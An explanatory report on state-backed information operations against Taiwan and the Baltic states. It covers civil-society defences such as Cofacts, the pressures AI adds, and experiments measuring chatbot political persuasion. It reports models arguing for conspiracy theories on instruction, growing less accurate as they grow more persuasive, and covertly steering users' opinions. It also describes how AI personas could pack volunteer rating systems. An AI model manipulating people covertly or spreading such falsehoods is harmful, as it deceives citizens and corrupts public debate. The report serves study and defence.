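# Civil-society defences against state-backed information operations, and how they hold up against AI

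## State-backed information operations and the defences against them

An information operation is an organised, usually concealed effort to shape what a population believes or how it acts. It is state-backed when a government runs it, pays for it or directs it. Much of the material is disinformation, meaning content that its source knows is false or misleading. But an operation can also select and arrange true facts to mislead, and Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, suspect that this is more common and more influential than outright lying. In its fourth report on foreign information threats, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, defines the problem as manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour, whether or not the content is false. Most of this behaviour breaks no law.

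China has targeted Taiwan with state-backed information operations for years, and Russia has done the same to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Volunteers, journalists and officials in these countries built some of the best-known defences, mostly to counter human propagandists. AI now lets an attacker write, translate and reword messages at very little cost, so it matters which of those defences have worked and which would still work against AI.

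### The steps of an operation

Analysts usually break an operation into a sequence of steps called a "kill chain", a term from cybersecurity. If an attack needs every step, a defender can stop it by blocking one. In *Influence Operations Kill Chain* (2019), the security technologist Bruce Schneier lists eight steps but argues that they overlap, that attackers skip some, and that blocking only one is not enough. The EEAS begins its own chain earlier, with budgets, contractors and web domains. Volunteers and fact-checkers rarely see that part and instead encounter a shorter sequence of five steps.

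The attacker first chooses a division or fear that already exists. According to the EEAS, Russian operations around elections in 2025 used immigration in Germany, hostility to refugees in Poland, and invented claims of imminent war in Moldova. The attacker then makes content, such as a fake news report, a forged document or a deepfake (video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not). Schneier notes that a core of fact helps a falsehood spread, which is why stolen emails with a few forgeries mixed in are so useful.

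The third stage is planting, which means placing the content where an audience will see it, without its author's name. Operators can use a fabricated local news site or a persona, which is an invented online identity with a history and a character, run by a person, software or both. Of the roughly 3,000 most active channels that the EEAS mapped for 2025, only 9.5% were official or state-controlled outlets. Next, networks of accounts amplify the item by reposting, liking and replying, until ranking algorithms score it as popular and readers believe it is. Finally, real people spread it, for example when a politician repeats it or someone forwards it to a family chat group. The story then no longer depends on the accounts that started it, so deleting them does little to stop it.

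A case from September 2018 shows how much harm the last two steps can do. After Typhoon Jebi closed Kansai airport near Osaka, social media reports accused Taiwan's representative office there of leaving hundreds of Taiwanese tourists stranded. The reports later proved to be fabricated, but politicians and online influencers had already amplified them. Su Chii-cherng, the diplomat at the centre of the accusations, killed himself. Kao (2021), in *Taiwan's Response to Disinformation*, dates mainstream Taiwanese concern about disinformation from his death. Kao treats the episode as a systematic influence operation, while the study's foreword reports only a strong suspicion of Chinese involvement. Such doubt is normal; the EEAS could attribute just 35% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia or China.

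### What Taiwan and the Baltic states face

China's government claims Taiwan as its territory, and both sides have tried to sway public opinion since the political split. Quirk (2021), in *Lawfare in the Disinformation Age*, traces this contest to the Chinese Civil War and to the radio stations that both sides aimed across the strait from the early 1950s. One Taiwanese programme posed as a mainland broadcast. China's army added "public opinion warfare" and "psychological warfare" to its political guidelines in 2003.

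Division and a sense of helplessness are more realistic goals for China's information operations in Taiwan than winning converts to unification, which is probably not their main purpose. Quirk cites an official Taiwanese poll from October 2019 in which 1.4% of respondents wanted unification as soon as possible. Domino Theory's *China Seeks to Shape the Cross-Strait Battlefield Through Cognitive Warfare* describes false stories, including one that China's coastguard was quarantining ports around Taiwan and another that Chinese forces were within nine kilometres of the shore.

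Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, counted 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, the Taipei Times (2026) reported in January. The bureau also counted more than 2.3 million pieces of disinformation and said Chinese technology and marketing firms ran the campaigns, according to The Tribune's *Taiwan's top intelligence agency says China using fake news sites, bot networks*. In April 2026, the bureau warned that China was prepared to interfere in that November's local elections through massive attacks on the government's service network (Taipei Times, 2026). The same bureau report counted about 860,000 disputed messages, made with generative AI, on foreign affairs, defence and the economy.

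In *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, Yu (2024) attributes Taiwan's exposure partly to a language shared with China, which makes mainland content easy to adapt for Taiwanese readers. Yu also cites an economy that still depends on China, a bitter party divide, and commercial media that profit from sensation. For Yu, the hardest problem is that foreign narratives mix with sincere domestic argument. A Taiwanese voter who distrusts the United States may have picked up that view from a Chinese operation or formed it independently.

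The Baltic states spent decades under Soviet rule, border Russian territory, and have belonged to both NATO and the European Union since 2004. Estonia and Latvia have large Russian-speaking minorities whom Moscow can address in their own language. Propaganda in the region often accompanies physical events. The EEAS describes drone incursions, sabotage and attacks on infrastructure in Lithuania and Estonia, among other countries, alongside information campaigns meant to steer public perception and test the response. It expects the Baltic Sea region to be among Russia's targets in 2026. Yet no Baltic state is among the fifteen countries with the most incidents in its 2025 data. That may mean fewer attacks, but the EEAS warns that it does not monitor every region or language.

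### Four families of defence

Fact-checking is the most familiar defence. It is a form of debunking, which means correcting a false claim after it has begun to circulate. Paid journalists do most fact-checking. In crowdsourced fact-checking, such as Cofacts in Taiwan and Community Notes on the social network X, volunteers write and rate the corrections.

Rapid rebuttal depends on rapid response, a standing arrangement to answer false claims publicly within hours. The ministry that a claim concerns usually answers it, and that ministry has the facts but also an interest in the outcome. Yu urges Taiwan's government never to confuse official clarification with fact-checking, and Kao found that Taiwan's civic groups deliberately keep their distance from the state even where their work complements the state's.

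Volunteers monitor the channels where hostile content first appears, then report accounts, answer posts or pass what they find to journalists and officials. Lithuania's "elves", who named themselves in opposition to Russian internet trolls, are the best-known example.

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they encounter it. It is also called psychological inoculation, after the psychologist William McGuire's proposal in the 1960s that a weakened dose of a manipulative argument builds resistance to the full-strength version.

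Governments can also use tools such as sanctions, prosecutions and pressure on platforms to delete accounts, which act on the attacker. The four families of defences above act on the audience or on what it sees, so their success depends on how they affect the people they are supposed to protect.

### The ladder of outcomes

Evaluators can look for that effect at four levels. Suppose that the defenders are fighting a rumour that Taiwan's ports have closed.

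| Outcome | What an evaluator measures | In the port rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Items answered | The defenders' own output | Corrections that volunteers or ministries published |
| People reached | How many people saw that output | Readers who opened a correction |
| Beliefs changed | What those people believe, against similar people who saw nothing | Fewer readers think the ports have closed |
| Behaviour changed | What they do, against the same comparison | Fewer people hoard petrol or forward the rumour |

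Most published figures measure output or views, because defenders can count what they produce and platforms count views. A high number for either doesn't guarantee that a message influenced anyone. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) point out in *Maps Without Destinations* that people can see a message without processing it, process it without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. They add that a fast public reply can give a hostile story an audience it would never have found alone, in which case a high count of items answered would hide a harm.

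The evidence for fact-checking is strongest on the third rung. Bateman and Jackson conclude from a large body of research that it can correct false beliefs about specific claims. They also find that correcting a belief often doesn't change attitudes or behaviour. For example, a voter can accept that a politician lied and still support that politician. Studies of prebunking usually measure discernment on this rung, meaning the ability to tell true content from false, rather than greater distrust of everything. A course that taught people to reject every headline would lead them to catch every fake, but it would also destroy trust, as an attacker would want. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin caution that even a real gain in discernment is mostly a gain in judgement under controlled conditions.

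The ladder applies to attacks as well. The National Security Bureau's count of 45,590 fake accounts measures activity, and the rise from 2024 could reflect more accounts, better detection or both. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite research on Russia's well-known 2016 interference operation on Twitter, now X. In that research, one percent of users saw 70% of the operation's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not call the operation a complete failure, since spreading distrust was also an aim. Still, if an attack changed few minds, a defence against it could have prevented little change in opinion, and a researcher would struggle to detect any benefit.

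### Why success is hard to show

To measure a defence's effect, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. Drug trials use a placebo group for this, but Taiwan has no comparable group because everyone there lives with the same operations and the same fact-checkers, ministries and school lessons. Even a citizen who never reads a correction may hear it from a neighbour who did. When a rumour fades after a rebuttal, the rebuttal may be the cause, but Langlois-Berthelot and Janin list other possible explanations: the news cycle moved on, another issue took over, a platform closed the accounts, or the attacker changed plans.

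Randomised experiments solve part of this. Researchers show a correction or a warning to a randomly chosen half of their participants and compare them with the other half. Most such studies lose realism because they recruit volunteers, show them selected posts and question them soon afterwards. Experiments at full scale are possible when a platform cooperates, but few defenders can decide who sees what on that scale. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin describe one experiment, covering 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American elections, in which social messages changed actual voting.

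Many accounts judge the defences by election results, which are poor evidence of either success or failure. In November 2018 Han Kuo-yu of the Kuomintang, the party friendlier to Beijing, won the mayoralty of Kaohsiung, and many Taiwanese believed Chinese disinformation had helped him win. In January 2020 President Tsai Ing-wen, whom Beijing opposed, won re-election by 57% to 38%. The foreword to Kao's study treats that result as a sign that the new defences were effective, and Quirk writes that Taiwan "effectively countered" the false information. But Quirk also names unrest in Hong Kong as a significant reason why Taiwanese attitudes towards China were changing. Voters had watched that crisis for months, and it could have produced Tsai's margin even without fact-checkers. A win for a candidate whom Beijing likes does not prove that the defences failed either, because such candidates also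 win on roads, wages and the unpopularity of the incumbent.

Better evidence would need measurements from before and after an operation. Yu recommends regular public surveys, with open data and methods, to give Taiwan a baseline of opinion, and Kao said ways to evaluate countermeasures were urgently needed. Survey averages could still mislead because, as Bateman and Jackson point out, the people who share the most falsehoods or are closest to violence matter far more than the typical respondent and are harder to study.

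### Five pressures from AI

AI strengthens an attacker in at least five ways, and a defence that works against one may fail against another. The port rumour illustrates each of them.

The most obvious effect of AI is greater volume. One operator with a language model can publish thousands of posts about closed ports in an afternoon, while a fact-checker still needs time to check each one. The European External Action Service (EEAS) found AI in 147 of the incidents it recorded in 2025, or 27% of the total, up from 41 incidents the year before. Much of the output was poor and drew little genuine engagement, so volume alone has helped attackers less than the growth rate suggests.

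Attackers can vary a message so that every copy is worded differently. One post might be a docker's complaint, another an innocent question about petrol, and a third a story about a parcel that never came. A volunteer's answer to the first does not obviously answer the others, and software that looks for repeated text finds no match. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about fake accounts, which are generally detected because they behave too much alike. Attackers have hardly used such variation yet. The AI texts that the EEAS examined followed near-identical templates.

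Personalisation means fitting a message to what the attacker knows about the recipient. For example, a shopkeeper might get a message about empty shelves, and a conscript's mother one about her son's base. Bateman and Jackson judged that targeted political messages have a modest effect, far smaller than their reputation suggests. But their review dates from January 2024 and drew on advertisements, which can't reply to the people who see them.

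A chatbot can answer a person's objections in private conversation, for days if necessary, where no fact-checker sees the exchange. Ordinary measures of reach miss this kind of persuasion. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses a commercial operation, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic in April 2025, in which a for-hire service used Anthropic's model Claude to run political personas for clients. Anthropic concluded that measuring such operations requires tracking relationship-building as well as viral spread.

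The fifth pressure on defenders' own organisations comes from fake participants, personas that join a volunteer system to manipulate it. A hundred of them might spend months rating corrections about football sensibly, then vote down the one about the ports. Crowd judgement depends on members judging independently, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI personas could train a warning system built on user feedback to approve the personas' own propaganda and flag legitimate opponents. Fake accounts are plentiful. The EEAS reports that in 2025 European police broke up a criminal network behind 49 million of them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous networks of such personas to be in wide use, though their components already exist. An attacker can pack a vote without full autonomy if a person directs enough accounts over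 a long enough period.

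## Experiments on how persuasive AI chatbots are

Researchers can stage the private chatbot conversations that fact-checkers never see. In a typical randomised experiment, some people chat with a model instructed to change their minds, and the rest chat about something harmless. Most of these experiments measure belief, the third rung of the ladder of outcomes, and a few also measure behaviour.

### Opinions on policies and candidates

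*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British politics from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, so an effect of 10 points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

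The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points. Conversations lasted about nine minutes, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid. People who only read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved 6.1 points, about two-thirds as far as people who talked to it. An attacker who can get ordinary posts read therefore already has most of a chatbot's persuasive power. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

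The team also varied the models, their training, their instructions and the information they had about each participant. The table gives the gain from each change, in points on the 100-point scale.

| What changed | Effect without the change | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
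| Software that picks the most persuasive draft reply, on open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same software, on commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive, but post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds, could matter more. The two releases of GPT-4o were about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers' estimate of the gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

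The draft-picking software should worry defenders most. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Propagandists can run such a model on their own computers, where no company can stop them by closing an account.

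When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Those figures come from models available in May 2025, so newer models may be more persuasive.

Chatbots can also shift opinions about candidates, though less reliably. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. Americans had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump, which would leave a chatbot less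 to add. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), a warning that a covert operation would not give.

### Why checkable claims persuade

The chatbots in these experiments were most persuasive when they used facts, or statements that looked like facts, although propaganda has a reputation for working through emotion and identity. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values). Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

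The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models. This is strong evidence that making more claims makes a model more persuasive, but not quite proof, because a model told to use evidence may also change the tone, structure or length of its replies.

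Two other experiments directly limited the information AI could supply. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, a model became substantially less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told it to use no factual claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and earned bonuses for good results, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. They took around 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In a second experiment, the AI led by 4.1 points against debaters who had since had extra coaching, but its lead fell to zero when the researchers held it to human length and speed.

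A likely explanation is that a person can usually answer one or two arguments but not twenty, and cannot check twenty statements during a chat. Even if each statement has little effect, the effects of the unanswered ones add up.

An attacker's AI persona that poses as an ordinary person on a messaging app can't send 294 words in under a second without revealing that it is an AI. It would have to write short messages with pauses between them, which would remove the AI's advantage over skilled humans. But it would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, and one operator could run thousands of such conversations at once.

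The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate across all conversations. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive settings produced 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. This amounts to roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

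The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the chats persuade. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A fact-checker who corrected all seven false claims would still leave about fifteen accurate ones, chosen to support the same conclusion.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that chatbots give less reliable facts when they support right-wing positions. According to Nature Asia, this imbalance occurred even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

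### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested disinformation more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In a check of the theories, 91% were rated false.

The first of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable, so the truth had no advantage on average. But the case against a theory was more likely to change minds a great deal, moving 16% of those who heard it by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for the case in favour. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies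 as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted conspiracies just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points.

Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The gain in belief shrank to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. Some gain remained because a model can mislead by picking out true statements and omitting context. Human propagandists use the same method, and a fact-checker checking such statements one at a time finds no errors.

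Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 all promoted the theories when told to, and raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of use, but attackers can still choose a different model.

These numbers are not a reliable forecast, for two reasons. The participants all chose theories they were already unsure about, so the results do not cover firm believers or firm sceptics. A correction immediately after the chat more than reversed the effect, but few targets of a real operation would receive one so quickly.

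### From belief to action

The last step of an information operation depends on real people passing the story on, and the chatbots were less effective at getting people to do this. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to draft a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the chat, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After a chat with Claude, Gemini or Grok in favour of the theory, the proportion willing to post in support of it rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Chats against the theory cut that proportion by 24 points. People may be more careful with their reputations than with their private beliefs. Nobody published their posts, so the experiment measured only intentions.

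Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare, with their own names and email addresses. Talking to a chatbot for about seven minutes raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

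The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of the eight tested in the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not support the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss those signatures. They may matter more than changed opinions to an operation that aims to divide a country, since it can stir up people who already agree with it without converting anyone.

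### Personalisation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalising a model's arguments made them only slightly more persuasive, although popular accounts often assume that a model with enough personal data could find the right argument for each individual. They put participants' initial ratings and reasons into the model's instructions, and trained both models and the draft-picking software on personal details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had already found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

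Much larger figures have also been cited. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation a decisive factor and cites a debate experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In that experiment, GPT-4 with personal information had a 64.4% success rate, and the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than for a human without such information. These appear to be the same result, since raising even odds by 81.2% gives a 64.4% chance. More importantly, this comparison cannot show how much the personal data contributed, because it also replaces the human with GPT-4. Hackenburg and colleagues instead compared AI with and without personal data.

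Some of the other positive results rely on weaker measures. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated AI messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) notes that people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely correlate with its actual effect.

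The 2026 evidence on personalisation is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so personalising could backfire for an attacker with poor data. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that fitting replies to their context can help when answering hostile posts, which would be useful to defenders too.

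Part of the disagreement is over what "personalisation" means. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that researchers have tailored messages to very different things, from initial opinions to demographics, and suggests that personality or moral values might work better. Even a chatbot without personal data can respond to what someone writes, so the control conversations were already partly personal. The small estimate of 0.43 points therefore covers only what a short file on the participant added. It does not show what a model could do with a year of someone's private messages, which hardly anyone has tested. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly personalised its messages.

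### From a paid chat to an electorate

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot, whereas a real campaign has to get people's attention first. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that most experiments test only the second. In two surveys of 10,417 Americans, they found that Claude was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. They still judged that chatbots posed no substantial threat at the time, because a campaign can buy more advertising far more easily than it can get millions of people to chat. Newer models may have widened the cost gap. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026),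 which covers seven models and 19,145 people, found the models more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

A chatbot's average effect on an electorate depends on how many voters give it their attention, because it equals the share of voters who have the conversation multiplied by the effect on those voters. If 1% of voters have a conversation that moves them 10 points, the average voter moves 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 point. With the most persuasive settings that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, the average shift at the same 1% is still only 0.16 point. If 60% of the effect fades within a month, a 0.1-point shift in October shrinks to 0.04 point in November.

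The 1% is an illustration. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the closest thing to a real figure, which comes from Anthropic. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Because these are shares of conversations rather than people, the share of voters who ever discuss an election with a chatbot could be well above 1%. At that rate, someone who has 200 conversations with a chatbot would discuss an election in about one of them. Most of those election conversations would involve no attempt to persuade the voter.

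Velez and colleagues also tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

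The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary within the group. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the single conversation and by 1 point after the covert persuasion, and the smaller shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models were capable of persuading people. In a separate online test, a single conversation with Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two models behind the assistant, moved opinion on basic income by 0.815 standard deviations.

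Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Four in ten participants with the covert assistant never saw it mention basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Still, the secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered at least one relevant argument by 51 percentage points. If each of those encounters had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. A typical covert mention came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and was probably too brief to build an argument. Multiplying reach by the effect of a full conversation in a laboratory therefore overestimates the effect of brief mentions.

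Participants whose assistant was secretly instructed to persuade them were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch a company doing this by sending its chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the replies. This check would not work on a persona in someone's private messages, because outsiders cannot test an account they do not know about. But a foreign operator without a popular chatbot of its own has to find and approach each target, which makes the attention problem harder.

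A small average shift can still decide a close race. If a shift of 0.1 point means that one voter in a thousand switches sides, then 20 out of 20,000 voters switch, which narrows the gap between two candidates by 40 votes. That is enough to decide some local contests. An attacker can also reach 10% of voters in one marginal district instead of 1% everywhere, which would raise the local shift to a full point. These conversions are rough, because a shift on an opinion scale does not translate directly into votes, and the people most willing to discuss politics with a chatbot are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

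Repeated contact could make the sum too low, since a second conversation might restore what had faded from the first. The effect can also fade slowly. In one of Chen and colleagues' surveys, about 57% of the chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration remained after five weeks. But Velez and colleagues found no sign that repetition made the chatbot more persuasive. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most chances to bring up basic income had 2.4 times as many persuasive exchanges as those whose chats offered the fewest, yet their opinions shifted no more. Those exchanges were short mentions, so the result may not hold for a persona that argues at length every week.

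Companion apps, where people talk to an AI character as a friend or partner, would remove the attention problem because users come back every day without prompting. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which personalisation made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool. It is less clear whether friendship makes people easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people more if they trusted AI, but less if they used it often. In the eight-week experiment, participants who trusted the assistant beforehand shifted by 0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the others, but the difference could have been due to chance, and they had known the assistant for only about four weeks.

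## Cofacts: volunteer fact-checking in Taiwan's private chats

False stories in private chats were a problem in Taiwan long before chatbots could argue about politics. LINE, a Japanese messaging app, has more than 90% of the Taiwanese market, and people use it to forward rumours between family and neighbourhood groups. Since 2016, the volunteer project Cofacts has let anyone who doubts a message send it to a chatbot and get back an answer written by another member of the public.

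### Why outsiders cannot monitor LINE

People outside a LINE group never see what circulates in it, as Nieman Lab's *Line is another chat app rife with spam, scams, and bad information* (2018) points out. On an open network such as X, a researcher can search for a phrase, count how often accounts have shared it and look for the account that posted it first. LINE groups have no public page to search, so a fact-checker may never learn that a rumour exists, and has nowhere to post a correction that the same readers would find. LINE can't help, because it can't disclose user data to fact-checkers, according to Stempeck's *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts* (2023).

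Members of the group do see the message, but rebutting it takes a search and some reading, while forwarding it takes one tap. A rebuttal can also cause a family argument. Young Taiwanese often find it awkward to confront older relatives in a group chat, according to Splice's *At Cofacts in Taiwan, volunteer editors and a time-saving chatbot*.

Johnson Liang, a software developer, used to look up dubious messages himself and realised that other people were probably doing the same work alone. He and Billion Lee founded Cofacts to pool that work. Both belong to g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a Taiwanese community of volunteers who build software for public use. Cofacts relies on people in private chats to decide which messages to forward to it, so nobody has to read chats without permission. Its database is therefore incomplete, because it includes only messages that made at least one recipient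 suspicious enough to ask, and misses any lie that convinces everyone who reads it.

### How a message gets an answer

Suppose a LINE group receives a version of the port rumour: "My cousin works at Keelung harbour. No ships since Tuesday. Fill your tank tonight." One member forwards it to the Cofacts chatbot, which searches a database of earlier messages for the same or similar text. If it finds a match that already has a reply, it sends the member that reply immediately.

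The founders first tried to manage without volunteers. Their original bot added words such as "debunk" to the message and searched the web, but the top results were as likely to come from reliable sources as from content farms, sites that churn out articles to attract clicks. So they added a public website where people write the answers.

If the port rumour has no match, the member can submit it to the database, which anyone can read. Volunteers choose what to work on from lists of unanswered messages, and Cofacts steers them towards those with more than two reports. The volunteer who takes on the port rumour labels it as containing true information, misinformation or a personal perspective. They then write a short explanation, ideally identifying the false part in the first paragraph, and link to sources such as the harbour's shipping schedule. The "personal perspective" label is useful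 against information operations, which often work through opinion and selected facts. A volunteer can't mark an opinion such as "the government would never defend the ports" as false, but can link to people who argue otherwise.

Cofacts also advises volunteers to find the part of a message that would upset them if they received it, and to answer that. In this case, that part is probably the petrol. A volunteer who gets stuck can post partial findings for someone else to finish.

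Other users vote the reply up or down and give their reasons. Anyone can add a competing reply, and votes help decide which one readers see first. The chatbot also asks people whether the reply was useful, and volunteers can read the feedback and rewrite the reply. LINE has donated a paid feature that lets the chatbot notify people who asked before an answer existed. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, Cofacts used the feature to follow up with people who had reported rumours about her ties to local parties. Users can also add the chatbot to a group chat, where it can correct an older relative so that a younger one doesn't have to.

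Everyone who later forwards the same message gets the stored reply without further work from the volunteer, so a small group can serve a large public. Stempeck reports that in one month of mid-2022, more than 57,000 people used the chatbot and more than 500,000 visited the website. Cofacts also gives its data away, and other companies' chatbots use it. Rights CoLab, a human rights group, says those chatbots get hundreds of millions of hits a year, although hits don't measure how many people read the replies or changed their minds.

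### Who runs Cofacts and who pays for it

Cofacts has no chief editor. According to *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management* (Chen, 2026), any registered user can write or rate replies under a pseudonym and without proof of expertise. Newcomers have as much authority as the founders. Members debate new features, funding and rules in public, and the project publishes its code, messages, replies and ratings. Cofacts shows competing replies side by side and leaves readers to judge, whereas Community Notes on X holds a note back until enough raters agree on it.

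This openness is appealing in a polarised country where many people would distrust a correction from a ministry or a newspaper. But nobody guarantees that a reply is right, and Cofacts warns that some are wrong or incomplete. Chen accepts that the design cannot rule out bias or coordinated manipulation, and relies on other users to challenge bad replies in public.

That safeguard needs enough honest people to do the challenging. Using statistics that Cofacts published in 2025, Chen counts about 250 new messages a week from around 210 users, and only 12 volunteers who answer them. A dozen long-running fake accounts would match the active volunteers in number. They could vote a misleading reply to the top, and someone reading it on LINE would have little reason to suspect anything. Chen reports no such takeover, but with so few volunteers, an attempt would require few resources.

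Rights CoLab reports larger figures of more than 2,000 volunteer editors and 650 new messages a week. The two accounts may not conflict, since the 2,000 could include everyone who ever wrote a reply, and the message counts may come from different years. The count of a dozen people working in a given week is the better guide to how Cofacts would cope with an attack.

Cofacts is free to use and carries no advertising. It runs on small donations, occasional grants (including one from g0v) and unpaid work. The Open Culture Foundation, which supports open-source projects in Taiwan, handles its crowdfunding. Chen says Cofacts has no legal form, so nobody can buy it, but also reports that the core team set up a legal body, the Taiwan Facts & Technology Association, in 2023 to help with fundraising. Presumably the association handles the money while the community still runs the site.

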